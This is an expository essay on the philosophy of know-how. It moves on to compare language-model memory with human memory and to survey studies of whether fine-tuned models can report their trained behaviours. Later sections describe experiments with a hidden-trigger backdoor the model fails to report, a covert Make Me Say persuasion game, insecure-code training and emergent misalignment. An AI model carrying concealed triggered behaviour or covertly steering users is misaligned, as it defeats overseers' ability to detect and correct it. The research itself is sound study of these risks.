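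Some philosophers develop this reply by treating the mind as "fragmented", with different sets of beliefs guiding different activities. One set would guide the player's eyes and another her answers to questions. Brownstein and Michaelson object that people with fragmented beliefs are irrational, but the players do not seem irrational. Pavese answers that it is not irrational to think about the same man in two ways without realising that he is the same man. This seems right, since the player cannot easily discover her mistake while she is watching the ball.

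The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, which relies on a functional view of belief that Stalnaker also holds. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it, together with your other beliefs, were true. Applied to Athena, an invented player who catches the ball in game after game, the reasoning is as follows:

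1. Whenever Athena tries to catch the ball, she uses a certain method, which includes looking ahead of it.
2. If that method is a way for her to catch the ball, using it will tend to satisfy her desire to catch it.
3. She is therefore disposed to act as someone would who believed that the method is a way for her to catch the ball.
4. On the functional view, this is what believing it amounts to, whatever she says about her eyes.

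Without some restriction, this reasoning wrongly implies that Hawley's Susie, who unknowingly taps her cigarette pack whenever she tries to annoy Joe, believes that tapping is a way to annoy him. The encyclopedia's version requires the behaviour to be intentional, which excludes Susie's tapping. But this requirement may also exclude Athena's eye movements, since she does not know that she makes them.

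A better distinction may be that practice would presumably change Athena's eye movements if they stopped helping her catch the ball, whereas Susie would go on tapping even if Joe stopped minding. If behaviour reveals a belief only when it is sensitive to success in this way, Athena has the belief and Susie does not.

On this definition, the ball players are no longer a counterexample to intellectualism, but intellectualism also becomes a more modest claim. Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means considering truths and then applying them, and Stalnaker rejects it too. The encyclopedia follows Stalnaker in suggesting that intellectualism about know-how may be best understood as a form of *anti*-intellectualism about knowledge and belief. Intellectualists can say that a player who misdescribes her own eye movements knows how she catches the ball, but only because they no longer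 hold that people must be able to recognise their own knowledge of facts.

### Noë's dog and the argument from grammar

In *Against intellectualism* (2005), Noë objected to intellectualism without relying on amnesia. He was responding to Stanley and Williamson's argument from grammar, which Stanley developed at greater length in *Know How* (2011).

Noë's dog, Pip, knows how to catch a Frisbee. If all know-how is knowledge of facts, as intellectualism holds, Pip must be able to grasp facts. Stanley and Williamson had argued that attributing know-how to dogs poses no special problem, because we also say that a dog knows *that* he will get a treat after dinner. Noë replied that the way we talk about Pip cannot settle what he knows. He thinks Pip is not clever enough to grasp such facts, though he admits that scientists disagree about whether dogs can. He objects that intellectualism would settle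 this open question by grammar alone, because nobody doubts that Pip can catch a Frisbee.

Intellectualists have several possible replies:

- **Animals do grasp facts.** Comparative psychologists often credit animals with concepts, so the conclusion about Pip is not absurd. This is less plausible for ants, although we also say that ants know how to carry food to their nests.
- **Animals have something different.** Similar behaviour can have different causes, so an ant's success does not show that it has the same kind of know-how as a person. Stanley and Krakauer take no position on whether animals can be skilled, as the passage that Stephens and Felix quote makes clear.
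- **Grasping facts is easy.** On the functional view, Pip may believe that this is a way to catch a Frisbee simply because of how he acts.

The functional view is the most direct answer to Noë, but it will not satisfy him. He wants to know whether Pip understands anything when jumping, and on this view the answer depends only on how Pip is disposed to behave. Intellectualists who suggest instead that animals have something different from human know-how have to explain why it seems so natural to use the same words for a dog and a child who both catch a Frisbee.

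Noë also defends the idea that know-how is ability. A common objection is the pianist who has lost her arms, but Noë compares her with a pianist who has no piano. Both have the ability but lack something they need to use it. Noë thinks the case for saying that the armless pianist has the ability weakens over time, because the brain areas that controlled her hands reorganise after amputation.

Stanley and Williamson's other example is a ski instructor who knows how to perform jumps that she cannot do herself. Noë says that if she used to do them, she is like the pianist. If she never could, she knows only how people do them, which Noë accepts is propositional knowledge. Kent Bach's 2012 review of Stanley's book *Know How*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, draws a similar contrast between "Karl knows how to apply for a passport", which is naturally about how anyone can apply, and "Karl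 knows how to curl his tongue", which is about Karl.

Many intellectualists have since moved towards Noë's view of ability. Pavese and Cath both now link know-how with being able to succeed. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, argues that intellectualism cannot explain even the cases that intellectualists had counted in its favour, like the pianist and the ski instructor. But Barker blames this failure on intellectualists' denial that know-how requires ability, and does not take it to refute intellectualism itself. If this is right, a person's inability to do something no longer helps decide between the two sides, because both can agree that she doesn't know how to do it.

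Noë's complaint about grammar has held up better. Stanley and Williamson say that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact in a special, practical way. Noë objects that this only turns Ryle's distinction into one between two ways of knowing facts. He also thinks their argument for a practical way of knowing is circular, because they need it to make intellectualism plausible and then cite intellectualism as evidence that it exists. Pavese tries to describe this way of knowing independently.

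Bartels and May partly defend the use of language as evidence. They point out that Ryle began by asking what we attribute to people when we call them shrewd or silly. He was studying descriptions of know-how as well as know-how itself. This is a fair reply to the claim that grammar is irrelevant to Ryle's question, but it does not show that grammar can answer the question.

Noë ends by suggesting that intellectualists may have the relationship backwards, and that knowing facts may depend on know-how. To know that a tomato is red, a person has to understand what red is, and that understanding probably consists in being disposed to call red things red, not in knowing more facts about redness. Noë does not develop the argument, but other philosophers, including Stephen Hetherington, hold that knowing a fact is itself an ability. For example, someone knows that she is in France if she can say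 so, justify it and answer questions about it. If they are right, the evidence from amnesia would show a difference between abilities, and an account of how know-how relates to propositional knowledge would have to start from know-how.

### Can cognitive science settle the question?

Schwartz and Drayson take no side on intellectualism, but they accuse its defenders of treating science inconsistently by welcoming findings that seem to support intellectualism and dismissing or reinterpreting those that do not.

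Stanley allows that science might show that our single concept of knowledge covers different kinds of thing. But he says that know-how could still be a kind of knowledge of facts even if scientists could make no sense of beliefs and knowledge as relations to propositions. Stanley and Krakauer use amnesic patients as evidence that skill requires knowledge of facts. In the same article, they also draw on Aristotle, everyday ideas about skill and the grammar of "know", and describe the result as "sufficient to refute" basic assumptions of neuroscience.

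Part of this criticism seems too harsh. Even if Stanley and Krakauer think that science cannot settle the matter, they can consistently point out that the amnesic patients received instructions, because this would only show that their opponents' evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it. But they also offer the patients as positive evidence for their own view, so they need to explain what they would have concluded if the patients had needed no instructions.

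Schwartz and Drayson similarly object that Stanley's earlier defence of intellectualism shows only that his view is consistent with the science. Stanley noted that psychologists divide declarative memory into memory for events and memory for general facts. He suggested that procedural memory might likewise be memory for a further type of fact, about ways of doing things. Brown objected that procedural knowledge would still be a different kind of knowledge from ordinary knowledge of facts. Schwartz and Drayson argue that, to gain support from the science, Stanley would have to show that scientists need propositions to explain skilled behaviour.

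Whether scientists need propositions to explain skill depends on what "propositional" means. In many cognitive science textbooks, a propositional representation has a sentence-like structure. Devitt and other critics argue that scientists rarely need such representations to explain skilled movement. They may be right, but a representation does not have to be like a sentence to be true or false. A map that shows a building north of a river is wrong if the building is south of it. Stanley says that his view does not depend on how the brain stores knowledge, so evidence that the brain does not store skills as sentences neither undermines nor supports it.

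Glick thinks that the two sides are often discussing different claims. Intellectualism could mean only that know-how is some relation to a proposition, or it could also mean that a person with know-how can use the proposition in reasoning and put it into words. Evidence from amnesia bears mainly on the stronger claim and arguments from grammar on the weaker one, so both could succeed. Schwartz and Drayson think instead that both sides want to know whether know-how is a relation to a proposition at all, and differ over what kind of evidence can answer the question. Glick's distinction is still useful for the patients and the ball players. Their inability to report what they are doing is strong evidence against the stronger claim, but only weak evidence against the weaker claim, which does not require them to report anything.

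De Brigard concludes that the evidence favours neither side. He rejects the argument from amnesia against intellectualism, but thinks Stanley and Krakauer's argument in the other direction faces a dilemma. They say that a skill has a "knowledge component". If this component is declarative memory, they have trouble explaining D.A., who performed normally once the experimenter had put the object in place, even though most of his scores on tests of declarative memory did not improve. If the component is something else, they have not said how an experimenter could detect it.

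De Brigard exempts some forms of intellectualism from this criticism, such as Pavese's, which starts from the idea that people can do something intentionally only if they know a means of doing it. In his view, "knowing how" and "knowing that" are everyday terms that do not correspond neatly to the categories that memory researchers use. Experiments cannot settle the debate unless philosophers restate their claims in terms that researchers can test.

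Some claims in the debate already meet this standard, such as Stanley and Krakauer's prediction about long practice with novel tools. If amnesic patients kept up with healthy people even after such practice, it would be hard to argue that skill depends on a growing stock of remembered facts. But an intellectualist who accepts Stalnaker's view could still say that the patients knew the relevant fact, because they acted on it.

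## Do language models have anything like two memory systems?

The argument from amnesia depends on people having more than one kind of memory, so that an injury can damage one and spare another. A language model also holds what it has learned in two places: its weights, which training changes gradually, and its context, the text it is currently processing.

If a company trains a model on hundreds of sentences about an invented film director, the information is stored in the weights, and the model may be able to answer questions about her in any later conversation. If a user instead describes her in a conversation, the model can use the information immediately but won't have it in the next conversation.

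Human learning can also be fast or slow. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*, a 2022 review, people can store something in declarative memory after a single experience, whereas nondeclarative memory builds up slowly. By analogy, a model's weights might seem to be its procedural memory and the context its declarative memory.

### Two ways of matching models to brains

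In the position paper *Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, Park (2026) argues that training a language model resembles forming implicit memory, which includes procedural memory, conditioning and priming. Park compares the context to working memory, and thinks models lack anything like the memory for facts and events that depends on the hippocampus. Park's larger claim is that models need such a memory to reach human-level intelligence.

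*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) instead likens a model's weights to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and its context to both the hippocampus and working memory. The comparison builds on a theory that James McClelland and others proposed in 1995. In that theory, the hippocampus quickly records particular experiences and later replays them, for example during sleep, and the neocortex slowly absorbs what they have in common. In the paper's comparison, fine-tuning corresponds to the replay.

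Whether we compare a language model's weights to procedural memory or to the neocortex affects how we interpret a model that does something it cannot describe. If the weights are like procedural memory, such a model resembles an amnesic patient who has learned a skill. If they are like the neocortex, which also holds general knowledge that people can put into words, the resemblance is much weaker.

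A language model's weights hold facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time without the answers in its context. The weights also hold abilities, such as writing grammatical sentences. Park cites evidence that people store words in declarative memory but rely on implicit memory to apply grammatical rules. A language model stores both kinds of knowledge in its weights, so the simplest version of the comparison fails.

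### Is training like forming a habit?

Park's argument rests on four similarities between training and implicit memory:

- **Gradual learning.** One or two examples barely change a model, just as one attempt rarely creates a habit.
- **Dense coding.** A model spreads what it learns across many connections. The hippocampus uses a small set of neurons for each memory, which keeps similar events apart.
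- **Learning from errors.** Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors, much as the brain's dopamine signals strengthen or weaken a habit when a reward differs from what was expected.
- **Automatic action.** Given a context, the weights determine the next word without reconstructing any past episode.

The first similarity is weaker than it looks. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted odd passages into the training of several models, one passage at a time. One passage linked the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also gave vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. Words spread the most when the model had assigned them a low probability in their passage, and this pattern appeared after a passage had been presented only three times.

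Most habits need far more than three presentations. But the spread of vermilion to unrelated questions fits Park's view that the weights do not keep new memories separate as the hippocampus does. This pattern was much weaker when the passage was only in the context. Sun and colleagues also point out that surprise prompts the hippocampus to store new memories, so in this respect training resembles the system that Park says models lack.

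Dense coding does not separate habits from facts either. In Park's own account, the hippocampus stores a sparse index to patterns spread across the cortex, so human knowledge of facts also depends on distributed patterns. The point about errors is sounder, since people can remember something whether or not they had predicted it. But a learning method does not determine what a system learns. Simple recurrent networks also learn from prediction errors, and a language model trained this way acquires facts as well as habits.

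Park compares a model's written reasoning to an abacus, which gives the right answer to anyone who follows the rules for moving the beads, whether or not they understand numbers. Every step of a language model's computation is automatic in this sense. But neurons also fire automatically, and people still reason deliberately, so automatic steps do not show that the whole process is like a habit.

The paper also gives examples of ChatGPT-5 failing at simple tasks. It added a row of 108 ones and got 120. It also knew that a building in the game StarCraft costs 200 gas, but when a user assumed that the price was 150, it invented a reason for the wrong figure. These are single examples, and newer models have overtaken ChatGPT-5. Park adds that success on such tasks would not show that a model has explicit memory, because its developers might have trained it on similar problems, so the results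 of these tasks can support Park's view but cannot count against it.

Park suggests a fairer test. Researchers could train a model without any multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply. Success would be strong evidence against the claim that models learn only implicitly.

### ImplicitMemBench

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitMemBench*, tried to measure implicit memory in 17 models directly. Their benchmark has 300 items, divided equally among three kinds of memory. In each item, the model reads some material, then deals with distracting text, and then faces a test:

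- **Procedural memory.** The model reads a rule and one to three examples, and has to apply the rule after 10 to 15 distracting exchanges. One rule defines a new operation, a Ω b = 2a + b², so that 3 Ω 4 is 22.
- **Conditioning.** In one example, a software tool fails whenever the user asks to "run diagnostics", but works for another request. After unrelated questions about the weather and installing Python, the user asks for diagnostics on a different server. The model passes if it chooses another tool or warns the user.
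- **Priming.** The model reads either a vivid passage, for example about deep-sea exploration, or a neutral one, for example about library classification. It then does a creative task, such as naming a data-compression program. A second model judges how far the vivid theme influenced the result.

For the first two kinds, only the model's first attempt counts.

| | Procedural | Conditioning | Priming | Overall |
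|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.7 | 67.0 | 49.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 49.7 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 48.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.7 | 35.7 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| Five doctoral students | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No model scored above 66% overall, and Qin and colleagues conclude that current designs lack basic mechanisms of implicit memory. All 17 models are from GPT-5's generation or earlier, so the scores may understate what the newest ones can do.

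The overall figure is also hard to interpret. A third of it comes from priming, where no model scored above 52. A model that matched the best score in every column would reach only 66. A high priming score is not clearly good, because the models that the vivid passages influenced most also broke more of their instructions. The students' perfect score on priming is puzzling too, since the scale measures the strength of an influence and its highest band ends at 95.

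The procedural items do not test what psychologists mean by procedural memory. Amnesic patients such as H.M. improve at a skill over many trials, but H.M. rarely retained information once his attention had moved to something else. He would presumably have forgotten the rule for Ω before the test, and so by the benchmark's definition he would lack procedural memory.

The benchmark measures how well a model uses information in its context when nobody points that information out. It does not test the weights either, because the rule or the failed attempts are still in the context when the test comes. Each item is about 500 tokens long, or a few hundred words. The task is more like asking someone to follow a rule written on the page in front of them.

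It did find a clear weakness in the conditioning items. Models succeeded 75.0% of the time when they had to adopt a preference, but only 17.6% of the time when they had to stop doing something. They learned to avoid jargon only 4% of the time.

Qin and colleagues also tried adding external memory, which stores notes for a model to retrieve later. Three such systems changed the overall score by between −2.1 and +3.9 points. But when the researchers chose and stored the crucial information themselves, Qwen-2.5-7B's conditioning score rose from 35.7 to 76.0. Much of its original failure therefore seems to have come from missing what mattered in the text, not from being unable to form a habit.

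### How flexibly can people use what they have learned?

Comparing how people and models use what they have learned in new situations is more informative. In *Dissociable properties of memory systems*, P. J. Reber, Knowlton and Squire (1996) had eight amnesic patients and 16 healthy people learn a task like weather prediction. An earlier study of such tasks, *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (Knowlton, Squire and Gluck), found that patients and healthy people both improved from 50% correct to about 65%.

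The patients in the 1996 study also learned at the normal rate, but did worse when later questions required them to use their knowledge flexibly. Another 20 healthy people rated whether each question recreated the training conditions or called for flexible use. The patients tended to do badly on the questions these raters thought needed flexibility. Reber and colleagues concluded that nondeclarative memory is relatively rigid, while declarative memory can be applied to new questions.

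Amnesic patients are not always inflexible, however. Butters and colleagues (1993) contrast two sets of findings. Glisky and colleagues taught patients to use a computer and found that their learning was "hyperspecific", so they struggled when the cues changed. But Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire found in 1988 that patients who had studied sentences coped with paraphrases of them as well as healthy people did. Those patients may have kept some declarative memory, which would explain the difference. Flexibility is therefore a useful sign of declarative memory but does not define it.

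### Facts in the weights and facts in the context

Berglund and colleagues found that a language model can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each written in 30 ways but always in the same order. For facts that began with a description, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when a new question contained the description. For facts that began with the name, it gave the right description 50% of the time. When a question reversed the order, accuracy was about 0% in both cases, and the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

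The same models could reverse a fact that was in the context. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. For celebrities whose parents it had named correctly, it could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time, even when the researchers counted one success in ten attempts as correct. This result is more tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in its training data.

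GPT-3 was less rigid than the amnesic patients, because it could answer questions it had not seen in training as long as they kept the order of the training text. People can also be bad at reversing things. Most of us find it much harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, though we would not have that trouble with a fact such as who composed a song.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of learning more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either through fine-tuning or in its context, and used mostly made-up words so that it could not rely on facts from its earlier training. One set of facts formed a hierarchy of 110 categories, with relations such as a "grud" being a kind of "abme".

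| Test | After fine-tuning | With the material in context |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing descriptions of invented celebrities | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Drawing a conclusion from two statements | Somewhat better than chance | Much better |
| Reversing facts in the hierarchy | Better than chance | Better still |
| Working out the properties of a category from its parent category alone | Poor | Only slightly better |

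The third row qualifies the earlier finding, because a model can sometimes reverse a fact from its weights if related facts support the conclusion. For example, someone who has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can use the second fact as further evidence that an eagle is a bird. Lampinen and colleagues also explain part of the failure with celebrities. The fine-tuned model always favoured names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question, and this tendency may have hidden some of what it knew.

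The advantage of having facts in the context does not by itself show that models have a second memory system. A model can read those facts during the test, like a student in an open-book exam, but it has to answer from memory when the facts are only in its weights. Reber's patients and healthy participants all had to answer from memory, so the human contrast is between two kinds of memory, while the contrast in models is partly between memory and reading.

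Knowledge stored in the weights also need not be rigid. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training material and write down reversals and other inferences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model did as well as one with the material in context, and sometimes better. The extra training let the model answer the kind of question that Park uses to show that it lacks knowledge of facts, although we might still describe this as learning more habits if weights are simply a store of habits, as Park suggests.

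### Which parts of the comparison hold?

The contrast in speed holds for current models, which can use a new fact in their context immediately but need further training to store it in their weights. The contrast in flexibility holds less strongly. Models are often worse at using newly trained facts in new ways than facts in their context, though this depends on what else the training included.

The human division between facts and skills does not carry over to language models. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, similar to taking a derivative, and tested it on new combinations of the rules. If the weights were a procedural memory, training should have been a particularly good way to teach a procedure. But the model again did better when the material was in its context than when it was trained on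 it, especially when it had few examples.

Leibo and colleagues' comparison with the neocortex fits these results better than Park's comparison with habits. Writing out inferences from the context and then training on them resembles the replay of experiences during sleep, except that researchers have to arrange it. The comparison is weaker for the hippocampus, which leaves a record that a person can recall days later, whereas a context leaves no record. A model that relies on its context alone is therefore closer to the patient H.M.

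A language model's weights encode both its behaviour and the facts it can state, so we cannot explain a gap between its behaviour and its descriptions by assuming that they are stored separately. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", which suggests another explanation, that training a model to give one kind of answer does not always enable it to give another kind that depends on the same information.

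## Can a fine-tuned model say what it has been trained to do?

A fine-tuned model can sometimes describe a behaviour that it learned only from examples, although nothing in its training asked for a description. Researchers test this in three steps:

1. They write examples of a behaviour without describing it. For instance, every example offers a sure prize and a gamble, and the answer is always the gamble.
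2. They fine-tune a model on the examples.
3. They open a new context and ask the model about itself.

Questioning the model in a new context stops it from rereading its earlier choices and describing those. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the internal state it describes, without that influence passing through the model's earlier outputs. A model that infers from its odd answers that someone has tampered with it doesn't meet this requirement, because any observer could infer the same from those answers.

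### Risky choices, insecure code and secret words

Most later work builds on an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models to be either risk-seeking or risk-averse. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models could then report these tendencies with significant accuracy. The training text never called the model risk-seeking, so the model could not simply have repeated a description. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that either the model has some access to its own tendency, or the training that made it take risks also made it describe itself as a risk-taker.

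Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reused three of Betley's set-ups and asked how little training is enough. In one, the model learns to prefer gambles, and in another, to write code with security holes. The third is a game called Make Me Say, in which the model has to get another player to say a secret word without using the word itself or letting the other player guess it.

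They trained the models with adapters. An adapter is a small set of new weights that training adds to a model while the original weights stay fixed. Where the model would normally multiply an input *x* by a large grid of weights *W*, a low-rank adapter adds a second term:

> output = *Wx* + *s* · *B*(*Ax*)

Here *s* is a fixed scale, and training sets only *A* and *B*. In the smallest version, called rank 1, *A* turns the input into a single number and *B* is a list of numbers that is the same for every input. A rank-1 adapter can change the model's internal state only along one line, by an amount that depends on the input.

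| Trained behaviour | One of the questions | Large adapter on all layers | Rank-1 adapter on one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Does it prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Does it write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 85% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | Which of ten words does it want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | The same, with "spring" | 68% | 56% |

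The percentages are the share of answers that Bozoukov and colleagues classed as self-aware. The smallest possible adapter did almost as well as the large one, except in the word game. Bozoukov and colleagues do not list scores for untrained models, so it is hard to tell how far each figure is above chance. Several questions also name the relevant trait. A model asked whether it prefers risk or safety only has to pick one of two words, which is much easier than identifying unprompted that its attitude to risk has changed.

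### One push with two effects

The success of such a small adapter suggests a simple explanation for these reports. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights, to always choose either the risky option or the safe one. They then measured what the adapter added to the model's internal state as it read a training example, and as it read an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along the same line.

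A steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add directly to the model's internal state, can replace an adapter that always adds roughly the same thing. Wang and colleagues found that steering vectors did at least as well as adapters at making the model describe itself as risky or safe. They also found that the ten words the vector for the safe model favoured most included "cautious", "cautions", "clarinet" and words for lowering or reducing in several languages.

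Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already has an internal representation of risk, which many of its other computations use, and that fine-tuning on gambles pushes the model towards this representation. This changes both which lottery the model picks and what it writes when asked about its attitude to risk.

If this is right, the report is grounded, because the same internal change causes both the choices and the description. But the report may involve very little self-knowledge. Lindsey gives the example of stimulating a model's neurons so that it tends to write "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the stimulation then supplies "love". The sentence is true, but the model did not need to register anything about its own state before finishing it. A model whose training pushes it towards risk could produce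 the word "risk" in the same way.

Bozoukov and colleagues found no sign of a general mechanism for self-description. The vector that made models describe themselves as risk-takers was almost unrelated to the one that made them describe themselves as writers of insecure code. When they applied a vector from one task to the other, only 10% to 22% of the answers counted as self-aware. Models seem to learn to describe each trained behaviour separately.

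The same explanation may apply to broader changes in character. Some models fine-tuned on wrong answers to trivia questions become toxic in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in GPT-4.1 and then reversed it with more training, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models did. Training that pushes a model towards harmful behaviour in general could change both how it behaves and how it rates itself.

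### Behaviours that models do not report

A constant push poorly describes behaviour that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues tested this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained Gemma to take risks when the trigger was present and play safe otherwise. It did this almost perfectly on new examples, but when asked whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than the original model, which had none.

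This is a clear gap between behaviour and report, though not a stable one, since Betley and colleagues had better results on the same task. Wang and colleagues found that a steering vector could also produce the trigger-dependent behaviour, so the failure to report it does not show that the behaviour was too complicated for such a simple intervention. Perhaps the training did not carry over to questions about the behaviour because "risky when the trigger is present" does not match any concept the model already had.

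Models can also fail to report more ordinary trained behaviours. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The model wrote 900 recipes, and a program replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter. Agarwal then fine-tuned the model on the altered recipes, without mentioning a ban.

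| Test on 100 new dishes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lists ingredients for a dish without any of the five | 4% | 89.7% |
| Names banned ingredients as ones it would avoid (average, out of five) | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Says a professional chef would use at least one of the five | 93% | 35.7% |

The trained model followed the ban in nine out of ten dishes but could name almost none of the ingredients it avoided. Reinforcement learning gave a similar result, with the model naming an average of 0.07 ingredients. Adding 20 examples in which the model described its own ban did not help.

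The last row of the table suggests why. The trained model had also largely stopped mentioning these ingredients when describing what other people cook. It seems to have learned to avoid the words, and it cannot report a ban on butter without writing "butter". Training for most other behaviours does not suppress the words needed to describe them, but this case shows that training can make a behaviour reliable while making the model less likely to describe it.

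Agarwal also found that a model's answer about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes 87.8% of the time, and concluded that the failure occurs only when models are asked to list their constraints. But the model in that test left out garlic in only 19% of dishes, so it is very unlikely to be one of the models that avoided all five ingredients in about nine dishes out of ten. The 87.8% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether those models could report their ban.

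### Learning random preferences

Questions about risk leave open how much detail a model can report. The random preferences that Plunkett and colleagues gave their imaginary agents are a more demanding test, which they ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each agent chooses the option with the higher utility, which is the weighted sum of the option's scaled attributes:

> *U*(*x*) = Σ *pᵢ* · (*xᵢ* − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

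Here *pᵢ* is the agent's weight for attribute *i*, *xᵢ* is the option's value on that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values the attribute can take. Scaling puts every value between 0 and 1, so a price in hundreds of dollars does not outweigh a capacity in kilograms just because its numbers are larger.

Suppose Gregor Samsa is choosing between two washing machines. The weights, ranges and machines below are invented.

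| Attribute (range) | Weight | Machine A | Machine B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ($300–1,300) | −40 | $500 → 0.2 | $400 → 0.1 | −8 | −4 |
| Noise (40–80 decibels) | +100 | 70 → 0.75 | 50 → 0.25 | +75 | +25 |
| Capacity (5–15 kg) | +20 | 8 → 0.3 | 12 → 0.7 | +6 | +14 |
| Spin speed (800–1,800 rpm) | −60 | 1,000 → 0.2 | 1,400 → 0.6 | −12 | −36 |
| Cycle time (30–130 minutes) | +10 | 80 → 0.5 | 50 → 0.2 | +5 | +2 |
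| **Total** | | | | **66** | **1** |

Most people would buy machine B, which is cheaper, quieter, larger and faster, but Samsa chooses A, mainly because he likes noise. A model that relied on common sense would get this wrong. The training example contains the two machines and the answer "A", but not his preference weights or the totals.

After training, Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights each model was using, because it might not have learned the intended ones. They gave the model 50 new choices between two machines for each agent and fitted a logistic regression to its answers. The regression finds the weights on the differences in each scaled attribute that best predict the choices. If the model keeps choosing the noisier machine even when the other is better in other respects, for example, noise gets a large positive weight. These estimates, the learned weights, had a correlation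 of 0.84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

To obtain the reported weights, they asked the model ten times for each agent how heavily it was weighting the attributes, and averaged the answers. The final step was to compare the two sets of weights. With Samsa, it might look like this:

| | Price | Noise | Capacity | Spin speed | Cycle time | Correlation with learned weights |
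|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | −35 | +90 | +25 | −55 | +15 | |
| An accurate report | −20 | +70 | +30 | −50 | 0 | 0.98 |
| A common-sense report | −80 | −70 | +60 | +40 | −30 | −0.28 |

The accurate report gets some numbers wrong but matches the pattern of the learned weights. The common-sense report describes an ordinary shopper's preferences. Across many agents with random preferences, common-sense reports should have about zero correlation with the learned weights.

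The correlation between learned and reported weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues also asked the original models, which had not seen the agents' choices, the same questions. The original models' reports correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights that the trained models had learned. This control matters because the trained models might have kept some common-sense preferences, which they could have guessed without knowing anything about what they had learned.

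### Training a model to report

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for a hundred new agents whose preferences the models had never learned, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models' choices for these agents reflected only their existing ideas about the characters, and the correlation between choices and reports rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

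The result for new agents is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the one for trained agents. A model's ideas about Valjean probably shape both its choices and its answers about him, and anyone with similar ideas could give a similar report. The extra training may have taught the models to express such ideas as numbers on the right scale. That would not be enough if the preferences were random, because the model would still have to know the particular numbers.

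Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models come close to the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes. The two figures measure slightly different things. Morris and colleagues averaged the correlations for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues calculated one correlation across all the attributes of all the agents. People also reported their own preferences, and the models reported those of characters.

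That last difference affects what the experiment shows, because a model might learn Samsa's taste for noise much as it learns any other fact about a character, then use this fact both to choose for him and to describe him. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting, and they allow that the training may have produced a disposition to give the right reports as a side effect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input, but they also note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. On the separate question of whether a model's reports are specific to that model, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that they mostly reflect a general theory of how AI systems behave.

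### Reports that emerge late in training

Plunkett and colleagues tested their models at the end of training, so they could not see whether choices and reports had developed together. Atkinson and colleagues used the same design with open-weight Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them repeatedly during training. They measured how strongly a model's choices correlated with the intended preferences and with its reports.

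Before training, the reports of every model except the smallest matched its choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues think this is because common sense shaped both the reports and the choices. Training on random preferences then broke the link. Models of every size learned to choose correctly, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the 32B model's reports began to match its choices again.

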